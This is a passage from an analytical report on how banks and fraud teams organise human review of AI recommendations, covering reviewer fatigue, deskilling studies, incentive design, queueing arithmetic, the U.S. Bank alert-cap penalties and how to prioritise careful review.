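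Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, found that Israeli judges granted about 65% of parole requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a break. Critics replied that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break. A bank that compares its reviewers' morning and afternoon decisions could likewise mistake a difference in cases for an effect of time of day if reviewers leave the hard alerts until last. To avoid this, it would have to assign alerts in random order or place comparable seeded cases at random times of day.

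The evidence from finance is weaker. In *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025) argue that constant false positives tire analysts and undermine their trust in the AI, but they reviewed existing literature and took no measurements of their own. One of their examples is Westpac, an Australian bank fined A$1.3 billion for more than 23 million breaches. They connect the case to overburdened, tired staff, but they also blame poor oversight and late reporting, which rested reviewers would not have fixed.

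Rotating reviewers among types of case gives them some variety, but it also gives each reviewer less experience with any one type. If a laundering method turns up 24 times a year, a specialist who receives every case sees one about every two weeks, whereas 12 reviewers who share them see two each per year. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so rotation could lead reviewers to miss more of the crimes that take experience to detect. A firm could rotate reviewers among two or three related types of case for several weeks at a time, and keep a specialist for the unusual ones. Before rotating anyone, it should try shorter sessions and more breaks, which may relieve fatigue without any loss of expertise.

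Variety alone may not make the work engaging. Faas and colleagues asked 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or settling borderline marks. The study is too small to show that these approaches catch more errors, but it suggests giving reviewers a more specific task than "check everything".

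### A new reviewer for the same customer

Suppose a reviewer closed the alert on the ten cash deposits in March because the customer ran a market stall. In June, the same customer triggers another alert. The reviewer remembers the stall and may look for reasons to close this one too, partly because escalating it would raise questions about the first decision.

If a launderer triggers three alerts and each goes to a different reviewer who misses 20% of such alerts, all three reviewers miss the launderer only 0.8% of the time, assuming their misses are independent. If one reviewer handles all three alerts and always repeats the first conclusion, the figure is 20%. But changing reviewers helps much less if they all see the same misleading AI note. If the note leads each of them to miss 80% of such alerts, the launderer gets past all three 51% of the time.

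The old case note can also pass on the first reviewer's conclusion. The firm could prevent this by giving the new reviewer the earlier transactions and documents but hiding the earlier disposition and reasoning until the new reviewer has recorded a decision. The new reviewer should then read the old file, because three alerts that each look harmless may together form a pattern.

Similarly, auditors who have approved a company's accounts for years may be reluctant to question them. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, and EU law generally requires listed companies to change their audit firm after ten. Research on whether rotation improves audits has produced mixed results. A new auditor has less reason to defend old conclusions but also knows less about the company. In a survey that GAO published in 2003, nearly all the largest US audit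 firms expected that, after a compulsory change of firm, the first year's audit would cost over 20% more than later ones, though these firms had an interest in opposing the rule.

Changing one reviewer within a bank is more like changing the audit partner than changing the audit firm, because the records and colleagues stay. A bank could limit handovers by bringing in a new reviewer only after, say, two consecutive closures for the same customer. It could also leave an ongoing investigation with the person who knows it.

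### Skill and unassisted work

A reviewer who always works with AI may get worse at working without it. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software was then automatically on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. The difference was 6 percentage points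 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a different test in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

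| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill after the AI was removed. The less experienced group did better while using it, but the gain didn't clearly last once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

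Timing may explain the conflict. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. Doctors used to the software marking suspicious spots may look less carefully on days without it and become careful again later, which would be a lapse in attention rather than a loss of skill.

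The Polish result may also have little to do with AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain the drop, because the study wasn't randomised, covered short periods and came from one country. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance.

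The 25.3% in the table is also hard to interpret. Even with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it was introduced, although the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. The patients may have changed, which could lower detection both with and without AI, or the doctors may have become less attentive, with AI making up for only part of the loss. The data can't separate these explanations.

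The Norwegian study can't rule out a moderate loss of skill among experienced doctors, because its results are compatible with a true rate after AI of anywhere from roughly 23% to 31%. Those doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they were unlikely to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

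AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

The Polish doctors performed 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so if AI did cause the drop, regular unassisted work didn't prevent it. A bank therefore can't assume that hiding the recommendation on 5% of alerts will preserve its reviewers' skills. The stronger reason for unassisted cases is to find out whether performance is falling.

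Such a small share also gives reviewers little practice with real crime. A reviewer who handles 28 alerts a day would see about seven unassisted ones a week. At a base rate of 5%, only about one of these every three weeks would be suspicious. To provide more practice, the bank could add seeded cases or have reviewers work without AI for a whole week at a time. The Norwegian results might favour week-long blocks, but this is a guess.

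### Moving between review and quality control

Teams develop shared habits, such as treating every market stall as low-risk or trusting one section of the AI's note. If the people who check the work share these habits, they will miss the mistakes that result. Reviewers who spend a month in quality control see how colleagues approach similar cases, and quality staff who return to the queue see how the AI's current notes can mislead reviewers.

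If the same ten people take turns, however, the whole team may keep the same blind spot. As with blind second review, at least one checker should come from outside the team. Second reviewers also need training, because they have to judge whether a decision was reasonable, not just whether they would have made it.

Checkers may be lenient with a colleague who will check their work next month. Removing names helps, but in a small team people recognise one another's writing. The firm can give some cases to both a rotating checker and a permanent one, and compare their results. The permanent checker also helps keep standards consistent as the rotating checkers change.

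### What compliance staff say about independent judgment

Researchers have paid more attention to laundering rules and detection systems than to the people who work with them. Menz (2024), in *Reorienting the lens*, argues that research often overlooks the experience of compliance professionals. For *Cops, Firefighters, and Scapegoats*, Eren (2021) interviewed 22 senior anti-money-laundering specialists at major US banks about a role that combines regulation, law enforcement and profit-making. *An Exploratory Study of Sociotechnical Issues for Anti-Money Laundering Workers* (Pyper and Wiese, 2026) was presented at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference. Because it is exploratory, it is better suited to identifying problems in the work than to measuring how much a quota or rotation scheme changes decisions.

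The largest survey is in *Rethinking Experts’ Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, 2024). It consisted of five single-question polls posted in LinkedIn groups. In total, 1,497 people who assess money-laundering risk took part, but each poll drew only 250 to 576 of them. Asked what most influences the quality of a risk decision, 54% of 344 respondents chose their organisation's policy. Asked how best to judge whether the perceived risk of a transaction is accurate, 47% of 477 respondents chose compliance with regulation and 40% chose compliance with internal policy.

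Experience didn't seem to reduce people's reliance on these frameworks. In the poll about accuracy, people with up to ten years' experience most often named regulation, while those with more experience most often named internal policy.

Ogbeide and colleagues also interviewed nine experts with an average of 13.4 years' experience. Seven stressed that banks impose strict procedures on every employee. One said they would report a transaction that still worried them even if nothing linked it to laundering, because "it would be safer for me". Another sometimes felt pressure just to "tick the box". The researchers conclude that, partly because they fear repercussions, experts often rely heavily on their organisation's framework and exercise less independent judgment as a result.

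The evidence for that fear comes from the nine interviews, not the polls. The polls measured which answer people chose from a short list, not how they decided real cases, and none of the questions were about AI recommendations. Following a sensible policy also isn't necessarily a failure of judgment. Still, the interviews describe a plausible risk. If following the official framework protects reviewers from blame, following an AI recommendation will protect them too once it becomes part of that framework.

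### How targets shift decisions

**Case quotas.** A quota that counts every alert equally rewards reviewers for choosing the quickest outcome. Suppose closing an alert takes 10 minutes and escalating it takes 40, because the reviewer has to write up the suspicion. In a seven-hour day, a reviewer with a quota of 30 alerts has time for only four escalations. On a day with six suspicious alerts, the reviewer must miss the quota, rush the other cases or close two alerts that deserve escalation. Giving more credit for longer cases and averaging the target over a month would reduce this pressure.

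**Agreement targets.** A manager may want reviewers to agree with the AI 97% of the time. In the invented queue of 10,000 alerts, the AI is right 9,450 times, so a perfect reviewer agrees with 94.5% of its recommendations. To reach 97%, that reviewer would have to accept at least 250 wrong ones. A minimum override rate of 10% would instead force reviewers to reject at least 450 correct ones. Managers can use agreement and override rates to decide when to investigate, but should not set targets for them.

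**One-sided blame.** Reviewers who get into trouble for missed crime but not for needless escalations have a reason to escalate almost everything. A reviewer who wants to minimise expected cost should escalate when the chance that an alert is suspicious exceeds

cost of a needless escalation ÷ (cost of a needless escalation + cost of a miss).

If the bank considers a miss 19 times as bad as a needless escalation, it would want to escalate any alert with more than a 5% chance of being suspicious. If a miss is 199 times as bad for the reviewer personally, the reviewer's threshold drops to 0.5%. About 0.55% of the alerts that the AI recommends closing are suspicious, so this reviewer would escalate each of the 9,050 unless its file showed that it was safer than average.

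The effect changes if managers forgive a missed launderer whenever the AI also recommended closing the alert. Agreeing with the AI is then the safe choice, because reviewers will be forgiven if they wrongly accept a recommendation to close but will take all the blame if they wrongly reject one to escalate. Reviewers who are afraid of missing crime can therefore still follow the AI when it misses crime.

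### Protecting independent decisions

The most direct protection is a rule that reviewers face no penalty for a reasoned override, even if it turns out to be wrong. The rule should define "reasoned", for example as citing two relevant facts from the records and the strongest fact against the decision. Managers should judge the override on what the reviewer could have known that day. They should also treat careless agreement with the AI as seriously as a careless override, or agreeing will still be safer for the reviewer.

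Performance scores should measure correctness in sampled and seeded cases instead of agreement or speed alone. They should count both misses and needless escalations, weighted by how serious the bank considers each. If a miss counts 19 times as much as a needless escalation, a reviewer with one miss and ten needless escalations scores 29 penalty points. A reviewer with two misses and no needless escalations scores 38, despite making far fewer mistakes. Reviewers should receive no penalty in cases where the second review found either decision defensible.

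In this example, a single extra miss changes which reviewer looks better, so a score from a few dozen cases shouldn't determine anyone's pay and is more useful for coaching. There is also little evidence that a bonus would help. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues on AI-extracted figures, the chance of a bonus for the most accurate workers didn't improve accuracy.

Unassisted cases take longer, so the firm should allow extra time for them. If they count the same as other alerts towards a quota, reviewers will rush them and the results will make unassisted judgment look worse than it is.

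Finally, reviewers need a way to report the AI's errors. Diaz and colleagues include analyst feedback in their proposed framework, which is conceptual and untested. The review screen could have a button for reporting a missing fact, a false statement or a wrong conclusion. In the example of the ten cash deposits, the reviewer would report that the note left out the transfer abroad.

The report should go to someone who can change the system and who isn't judged on how often reviewers accept the system's recommendations. That person should tell the reviewer what happened, since people will stop reporting errors if nobody replies. If the omission affects other alerts, the bank should also search for cases that reviewers closed based on similar notes. Time spent on a report should count as work. Otherwise, a reviewer with a daily quota has a good reason to correct the one case and say nothing.

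## What independent review costs in time and throughput

Hidden scores, blind second reviews and written reasons all take time, and a firm has only so many reviewers. Its queue keeps moving only if

cases × time per case ≤ reviewer time.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies the same constraint to institutions that review AI output, and calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the effect of having more work than time is less certain, because reviewers can either leave cases waiting or look at each one less carefully.

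### A day with 10,000 cases

Suppose a card-fraud team receives 10,000 cases a day and has 160 reviewer-hours to review them. That takes 20 people if each works on cases for eight hours a day, or 23 if meetings and breaks leave only seven.

In the larger experiment with the online merchant, reviewers took an average of 51.3 seconds per payment with the score and 79.2 seconds without it. At those speeds, 10,000 cases take 142.5 hours with the score and 220 without it. The team therefore had time to review every case with the score, but not without it.

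These times seem to include the 600 seconds that Amarasinghe and colleagues added for each escalation. Separating out the escalations changes the picture:

| | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewers | 105.8 hours | 121.7 hours |
| Escalations | 220 cases, 36.7 hours | 590 cases, 98.3 hours |
| Total | 142.5 hours | 220 hours |

Hiding the score everywhere is possible unless the senior reviewers' time comes out of the same 160 hours. If the seniors are a separate team, the first reviewers finish with 38 hours to spare, but the seniors have nearly three times as much work.

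The total also depends heavily on the length of an escalation, which the researchers estimated from conversations with the reviewers. When they tried 1,800 seconds instead, the team needed about 216 hours even with the score on every case. The reading times also may not carry over to a real queue. One reviewer found the experiment much less stressful than ordinary work because there were far fewer payments to review in the time allowed.

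The next table shows how much several practices slow review if everyone shares the 160 hours. It assumes that a short written reason takes 20 seconds. It also assumes that judge-first review takes five seconds longer than reading without the score, because the reviewer then looks at the recommendation, and that it leads to as few escalations as showing the score from the start. Nobody follows up an escalated seeded case, because the firm already knows the answer.

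| Practice, added to showing the score | Extra hours | Total hours | Share of 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 142.5 | 89% |
| Written reason on a random 5% | 2.8 | 145.3 | 91% |
| Seeded cases equal to 2.9% of the queue | 3.1 | 145.6 | 91% |
| Score hidden on a random 10% | 7.75 | 150.25 | 94% |
| Blind second review of 10% | 22 | 164.5 | 103% |
| Judge-first review of every case | 29.7 | 172.2 | 108% |
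| Written reason on every case | 55.6 | 198.1 | 124% |

Hiding the score adds about 28 seconds to a case, because someone has to review that case anyway. A blind second review adds the full 79 seconds. With 7.75 extra hours of reviewer time, the team could hide the score on 1,000 cases or give about 350 cases a blind second review.

With blind second review of 10% of cases, the team falls 4.5 hours short every day. The backlog grows by about 270 cases a day and reaches roughly 5,500 after 20 working days. The firm could avoid this if second reviewers only recorded that they would escalate and no senior investigated. Each second review would then take about 44 seconds and the total would be 154.7 hours, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements.

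### Why waits grow before the day is full

A team that needs 150 of its 160 hours still has time left over, but its cases wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a classic result from queueing theory to calculate the average wait:

W = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × [m ÷ C]

- W is the average time a case waits before anyone starts on it.
- m is the average reviewer time per case, including any later correction.
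- C is the team's capacity, in reviewer-hours per hour. For 20 people working at once, C is 20.
- ρ is the share of capacity in use, which equals the number of cases arriving per hour × m ÷ C.
- c² measures how much the time per case varies. It is the variance of that time divided by the square of its average, so it is 0 if every case takes equally long.

The formula works only if ρ is below 1. Above that, the backlog never stops growing.

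Hiding the score on 10% of cases doubles the average wait if variability (c²) stays the same. It raises the average time per case by 5%, which cuts spare time from 17.5 hours to 9.75 and raises utilization (ρ) from 0.89 to 0.94. The wait is proportional to both the average time per case and ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), which rises from 8.1 to 15.4.

Whether a doubled wait matters depends on how long the wait was originally. In this example, escalations alone make c² about 3, because most cases take under a minute and a few take more than ten. This raises the average wait from about 42 seconds to 83, which few customers would notice. But at 158 hours of work, the average wait would be seven and a half minutes, and each further hour of work would add more to it than the one before.

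Real waits would probably be longer. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, without extra clustering, but card fraud teams face holiday rushes and a bank's monitoring software may release a month's alerts at once. The formula also treats the team as a single pool. If first reviewers had 120 of the 160 hours and seniors had 40, hiding the score on 10% of cases would raise the seniors' work from 36.7 hours to 42.8, and escalated cases would pile up even though the first reviewers had time to spare. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore advise measuring the capacity of the scarcest reviewers, not the total headcount.

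Their model also gives the smallest share of cases that must take the faster route to keep a queue stable:

(hours needed by the slow route − hours available) ÷ (hours needed by the slow route − hours needed by the fast route).

Here that is (220 − 160) ÷ (220 − 142.5), or 77%. The team could hide the score on at most 23% of cases, and would have to stay well below that to avoid very long waits.

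### Busy reviewers check less

So far the example has assumed that reviewers take the same time over each case however long the queue gets. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that a sensible reviewer wouldn't. In their model, the reviewer chooses how many minutes r to spend checking a recommendation so as to minimise

(θ × r) + (K × π × e^(−κr)).

Here π is the chance, before checking, that the recommendation is wrong, and K is the loss if the error gets through. The symbol κ is the speed at which checking uncovers errors, and θ is the cost of making all the other cases wait another minute. The best policy is to skip the check if π is below θ ÷ (κ × K), and otherwise to spend

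r = ln(κ × K × π ÷ θ) ÷ κ minutes.

Suppose missing an error is as bad as losing 500 minutes of review time, and κ is 0.2, so three and a half minutes of checking finds half of the errors. On a quiet day θ is 1, and the reviewer checks anything with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. The reviewer spends eight minutes on a recommendation with a 5% chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, misses the error 20% of the time. On a busy day θ is 2, so the reviewer skips everything below 2%, spends less than five minutes on the same recommendation, and misses the error 40% of the time.

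In Dell'Acqua's model, reviewers skip checks to save their own effort. But here, even a reviewer who cares only about the firm's total losses checks less, so training and reminders wouldn't fix the problem. The firm would have to add reviewers or send them fewer cases.

The model also predicts that reviewers will check less when errors become more common, if those errors slow the queue enough. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulations, riskier AI drafts became more frequent, and the resulting congestion raised the threshold for checking from about 11% to 33%. Busy periods are often risky too. For example, a burst of fraud during a holiday sale would bring more cases and worse recommendations when reviewers had the least time to check them.

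These are theoretical results, with parameters chosen for illustration. A reviewer may also badly misjudge K in money-laundering work, where nobody reports what a missed launderer cost.

### Missed errors return as work

Skipping checks saves less time than it seems to if the errors come back. Bartolucci and Vivo describe the total time for an AI-assisted case as

average time = checking time + (chance that an error gets through × average time to repair it).

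In the main example, a person needs one hour to do a task without AI. With AI, the person spends half an hour checking, but in 15% of tasks an error gets through and takes an average of about 2.3 hours to repair. Including repairs, the average task takes 0.85 hours with AI, a saving of 15%.

But handling times vary far more with AI. Most tasks take exactly half an hour and a few take several hours, so c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If manual work would keep the team busy half the time, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only if manual work would keep the team busy more than 76% of the time. A manager who tracks only average handling time would see an improvement even when waits get longer.

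Financial errors don't always return to the team that made them. Card disputes often go to a different department, and wrongly closed money-laundering alerts usually don't come back at all. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the AI route seems to take less work than it does when repair work isn't measured, and money-laundering review is an extreme example. The queue can appear fast for years, until a regulator orders the bank to examine its old transactions.

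### What people do with less time

There seems to be no published experiment that gives financial reviewers different amounts of time for the same alerts. The best evidence comes from patent examiners, who also decide case after case under a time allowance. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied them in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*

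Each time the US patent office promotes an examiner, it cuts the hours allowed per application by about 10% to 15%, and examiners at the top get roughly half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman compared individual examiners' work before and after these promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

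IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) describes data on 1.4 million patent applications, in which examiners at a senior grade had a 29% higher grant rate than those at a junior grade. The researchers estimated that doubling examination time would lower the patent office's grant rate by 19 percentage points.

Promotion also brings experience and status, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of time as cleanly as an experiment would. But if experience alone explained the change, the extra patents should not have been worse than average. The estimate for doubling the time is less certain because it extrapolates from small cuts to a much larger increase.

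Patent examiners who run out of time to find a reason for refusal tend to grant the patent. Similarly, alert reviewers who run out of time probably tend to close the alert or accept the AI's recommendation.

A more recent warning comes from software teams, where AI lets programmers produce code faster than colleagues can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its staff to double their output. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

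This looks like nominal review, although reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The number of changes later reversed rose by less than the total number of changes, so the study found no clear sign that more bad code was getting through. The company also kept up partly by replacing some human review with automated review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 41% of the developers surveyed felt pressure to review faster than before, and some interviewees said the volume led to shallow or missed reviews. These findings are based on developers' perceptions, but they are consistent with the company's figures.

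### U.S. Bank fits its alerts to its staff

A bank can also keep its queue short by raising fewer alerts. U.S. Bank did this for years, and the official documents contain unusually detailed evidence of what it missed.

The bank's monitoring software gave accounts a risk score each month and raised alerts on those with the highest scores. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), the bank followed the software vendor's advice and fixed the number of these alerts instead of setting a minimum score. It cut the number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although it was growing. It also ran 22 separate rules for suspicious patterns and capped the six that typically raised the most alerts. These rules would not raise a new alert on an account within 90 days of the last one, even if the earlier alert had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR).

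The bank set its alert caps to match the size of its team. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) quotes an employee's note that the number of alerts worked was "based solely on staffing levels". The bank had about 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. Its anti-money-laundering officer had warned in 2009 that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin".

From 2007, U.S. Bank had investigators review a sample of cases that fell just below the cut-off, to see what it was missing. In November 2011 the staff reported that an average of 50% of the cases reviewed over the past year had led to a SAR. The Justice Department gives a range of 30% to 80%. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed about one SAR for every 25 alerts in 2017. These figures come from different banks and years, but the gap is so large that U.S. Bank's cut-off was plainly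 too high.

Some employees wanted to lower the cut-off, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 instead. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped them because they kept revealing a problem it was not addressing. The officer who complained about staffing had also written that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the results called for more alerts.

A consultant later estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more SARs from April 2006 to December 2008 if it had kept one of the caps, the limit on alerts from its monthly risk scores, at 1,000 instead of 500. That is about one SAR for every 29 extra alerts, a much lower yield than in the bank's own tests, which covered the pattern rules. At 15 minutes each, the 500 extra alerts would have taken 125 hours a month, less than one full-time investigator's workload. At an hour each, they would have taken three or four investigators.

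The bank eventually re-examined several six-month periods, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs covering more than $700 million in transactions. Of those SARs, 1,528 related to the suppressed alerts.

In February 2018, FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million and the OCC one of $75 million, and the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million under a deal with prosecutors. FinCEN counted the payment to prosecutors towards most of its own penalty, so the amounts can't simply be added. The amounts also covered other failures, such as unmonitored money transfers and inaccurate currency reports. In a separate case, FinCEN fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000, noting that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

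A bank does not have to review everything its software can flag, since any cut-off leaves something out. But U.S. Bank chose its cut-off to suit its staffing, had good evidence that suspicious activity lay just below it, and then stopped collecting that evidence.

Naito recommends capping reviewers' incoming work. Adding reviewers delays an overload only briefly when the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage. If it grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by 2.6 years, and the spare 17.5 hours in the card-fraud example would last about five months. But Naito has patent offices, courts and journals in mind, where an application over the limit has to wait. At U.S. Bank, transactions over the limit went ahead unreviewed.

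Nominal review can have the same effect as a cap, but the records look better. If 30 investigators click through twice as many AI-recommended closures as they can read, at least half go unread, yet the log shows that a person decided every alert.

### Which cases deserve the time

A firm that can't review every recommendation carefully has to choose between reviewing all of them briefly and reviewing only some of them carefully. In the earlier queue of 10,000 money-laundering alerts, the AI recommends closing 9,050, including 50 that are suspicious. Suppose the bank has 500 reviewer-hours for these recommendations. If reviewers divide the time equally, they have about 3.3 minutes for each, enough to read the AI's note but not the account records. If they spend 15 minutes on each careful review, they can complete 2,000.

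Assume that a careful review catches 80% of suspicious cases and a quick look at the note catches 20%. Assume also that the AI's risk ranking is useful, so that the 2,000 riskiest recommendations contain 30 of the 50 suspicious alerts:

| How the bank spends 500 hours | Suspicious alerts caught | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| A quick look at all 9,050 | 10 | The records behind almost every note |
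| 2,000 careful reviews chosen at random | 9 | 78% of alerts of every kind |
| Careful review of the 2,000 riskiest | 24 | Suspicious alerts that the AI ranks as safe |
| The 1,800 riskiest and 200 at random from the rest | About 24 | Most suspicious alerts that the AI ranks as safe |

Ranking cases by risk catches the most mistakes here, but it relies on the same model that made them. If launderers find a method that the AI scores as harmless, those cases go to the bottom of the list and stay there. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that people who learn a fixed threshold can aim just below it. They suggest making inspection partly unpredictable while still checking riskier cases more often.

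A firm can instead **rank cases by uncertainty** and review those the model is least sure about, as the online merchant does when it sends people the payments with middling scores. For recommendations to close, this is nearly the same as ranking by risk, because the alerts closest to the cut-off are both the riskiest and the most uncertain. For recommendations to escalate, ranking by risk puts obvious crime first, while ranking by uncertainty puts borderline cases first. Neither method finds cases where the model is confident but wrong. A firm could catch some of those by reviewing alerts on which two models disagree, or that look unlike anything in the training data.

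**Choosing alerts at random** catches few criminals, but it is a good way to measure what the other methods miss. The 200 random reviews in the table would contain only about 0.6 suspicious alerts. Over 20 such queues, they would contain about 12, enough to show that the AI's lowest-ranked alerts aren't as safe as they look. In this example, reviewing 200 random alerts instead of the 200 just inside the risk cut-off means missing less than one more suspicious alert per queue, because those 200 also contain few suspicious alerts.

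**By the benefit of a review.** More elaborate methods, which computer scientists call learning to defer, estimate where a person would improve on the model and assign cases until the reviewers' time runs out. In simplified form, they rank cases by

(chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the reviewer notices × cost of the error) ÷ minutes needed.

Suppose missing a launderer does as much harm as losing 5,000 minutes of review time. One alert has a 2% chance of being wrongly closed. Reviewing it takes ten minutes, and the reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing the error, so each minute of review avoids an expected loss of 8 minutes. A second alert has a 4% chance of being wrongly closed, but it involves a web of companies, so reviewing it takes an hour and the reviewer has only a 50% chance of noticing the error. Each minute of that review avoids an expected loss of about 1.7 minutes.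 The reviewer should take the simpler alert, even though it is half as likely to be wrongly closed.

This method uses review hours well, but it systematically neglects complicated cases, where sophisticated launderers are likely to be. A bank could reserve some specialist time for those cases. The method also needs an estimate of how well reviewers do on each type of alert. For money laundering, the bank would first have to get that estimate from seeded cases or blind second review. A more complete version would subtract the harm done when reviewers wrongly override the AI.

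Sudden changes in volume complicate any of these rules. The merchant's reviewers said managers often changed their priorities, for example between ordinary weeks and the Black Friday sales. A firm could decide beforehand which reviews to drop in a rush, and keep the random ones to measure how the rush affected its error rate.

### When open automation is better

In the example, reviewers check only 2,000 of the 9,050 recommendations, and the AI closes the other 7,050 without human review. This catches more than twice as many suspicious alerts as having someone look quickly at all 9,050, because the quick looks take up time that reviewers could spend reading the records.

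The advantage depends on the AI's ranking. A quick look at all the alerts would catch 10 suspicious cases. Careful review of 2,000 alerts catches 80% of the suspicious ones among them, so it does better only if those 2,000 contain more than 12.5. A random 2,000 would contain about 11, so the ranking only has to be slightly better than chance. If a quick look caught 50% of suspicious cases instead of 20%, the 2,000 would have to contain more than 31, and the ranking assumed in the table would fall just short. A bank can measure these catch rates with seeded cases, by comparing what reviewers catch at their normal pace with what they catch when they have 15 minutes.

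The comparison also changes the standard the AI has to meet. As described earlier, Lijo calculated how many clean audits would justify dropping a check that reliably finds errors. If the existing check finds only one error in five, the bank loses much less by dropping it. The bank should still compare automation with the careful review it could afford by hiring more people. Otherwise, a shortage of staff will become an argument for automating more. U.S. Bank, for example, could have doubled one of its caps by paying for a few more investigators.

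Open automation also makes errors easier to trace. When the records show that the AI closed an alert, the bank knows which decisions to sample and whose error rate it is measuring. If a reviewer's name is on every closure, the bank may retrain the reviewer when it should fix the model. To keep this advantage, the bank has to set the cut-off according to risk, keep testing a random share of the automatic closures, and move the cut-off if the tests find too many mistakes.

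Some decisions have to stay with people however much time they take, such as an EU bank's decision to refuse or drop a customer once Article 76 applies. Routine case closures make up most of the queue and are probably better candidates for automation. Reviewers can use the hours saved to read properly the cases in which a customer may lose an account.
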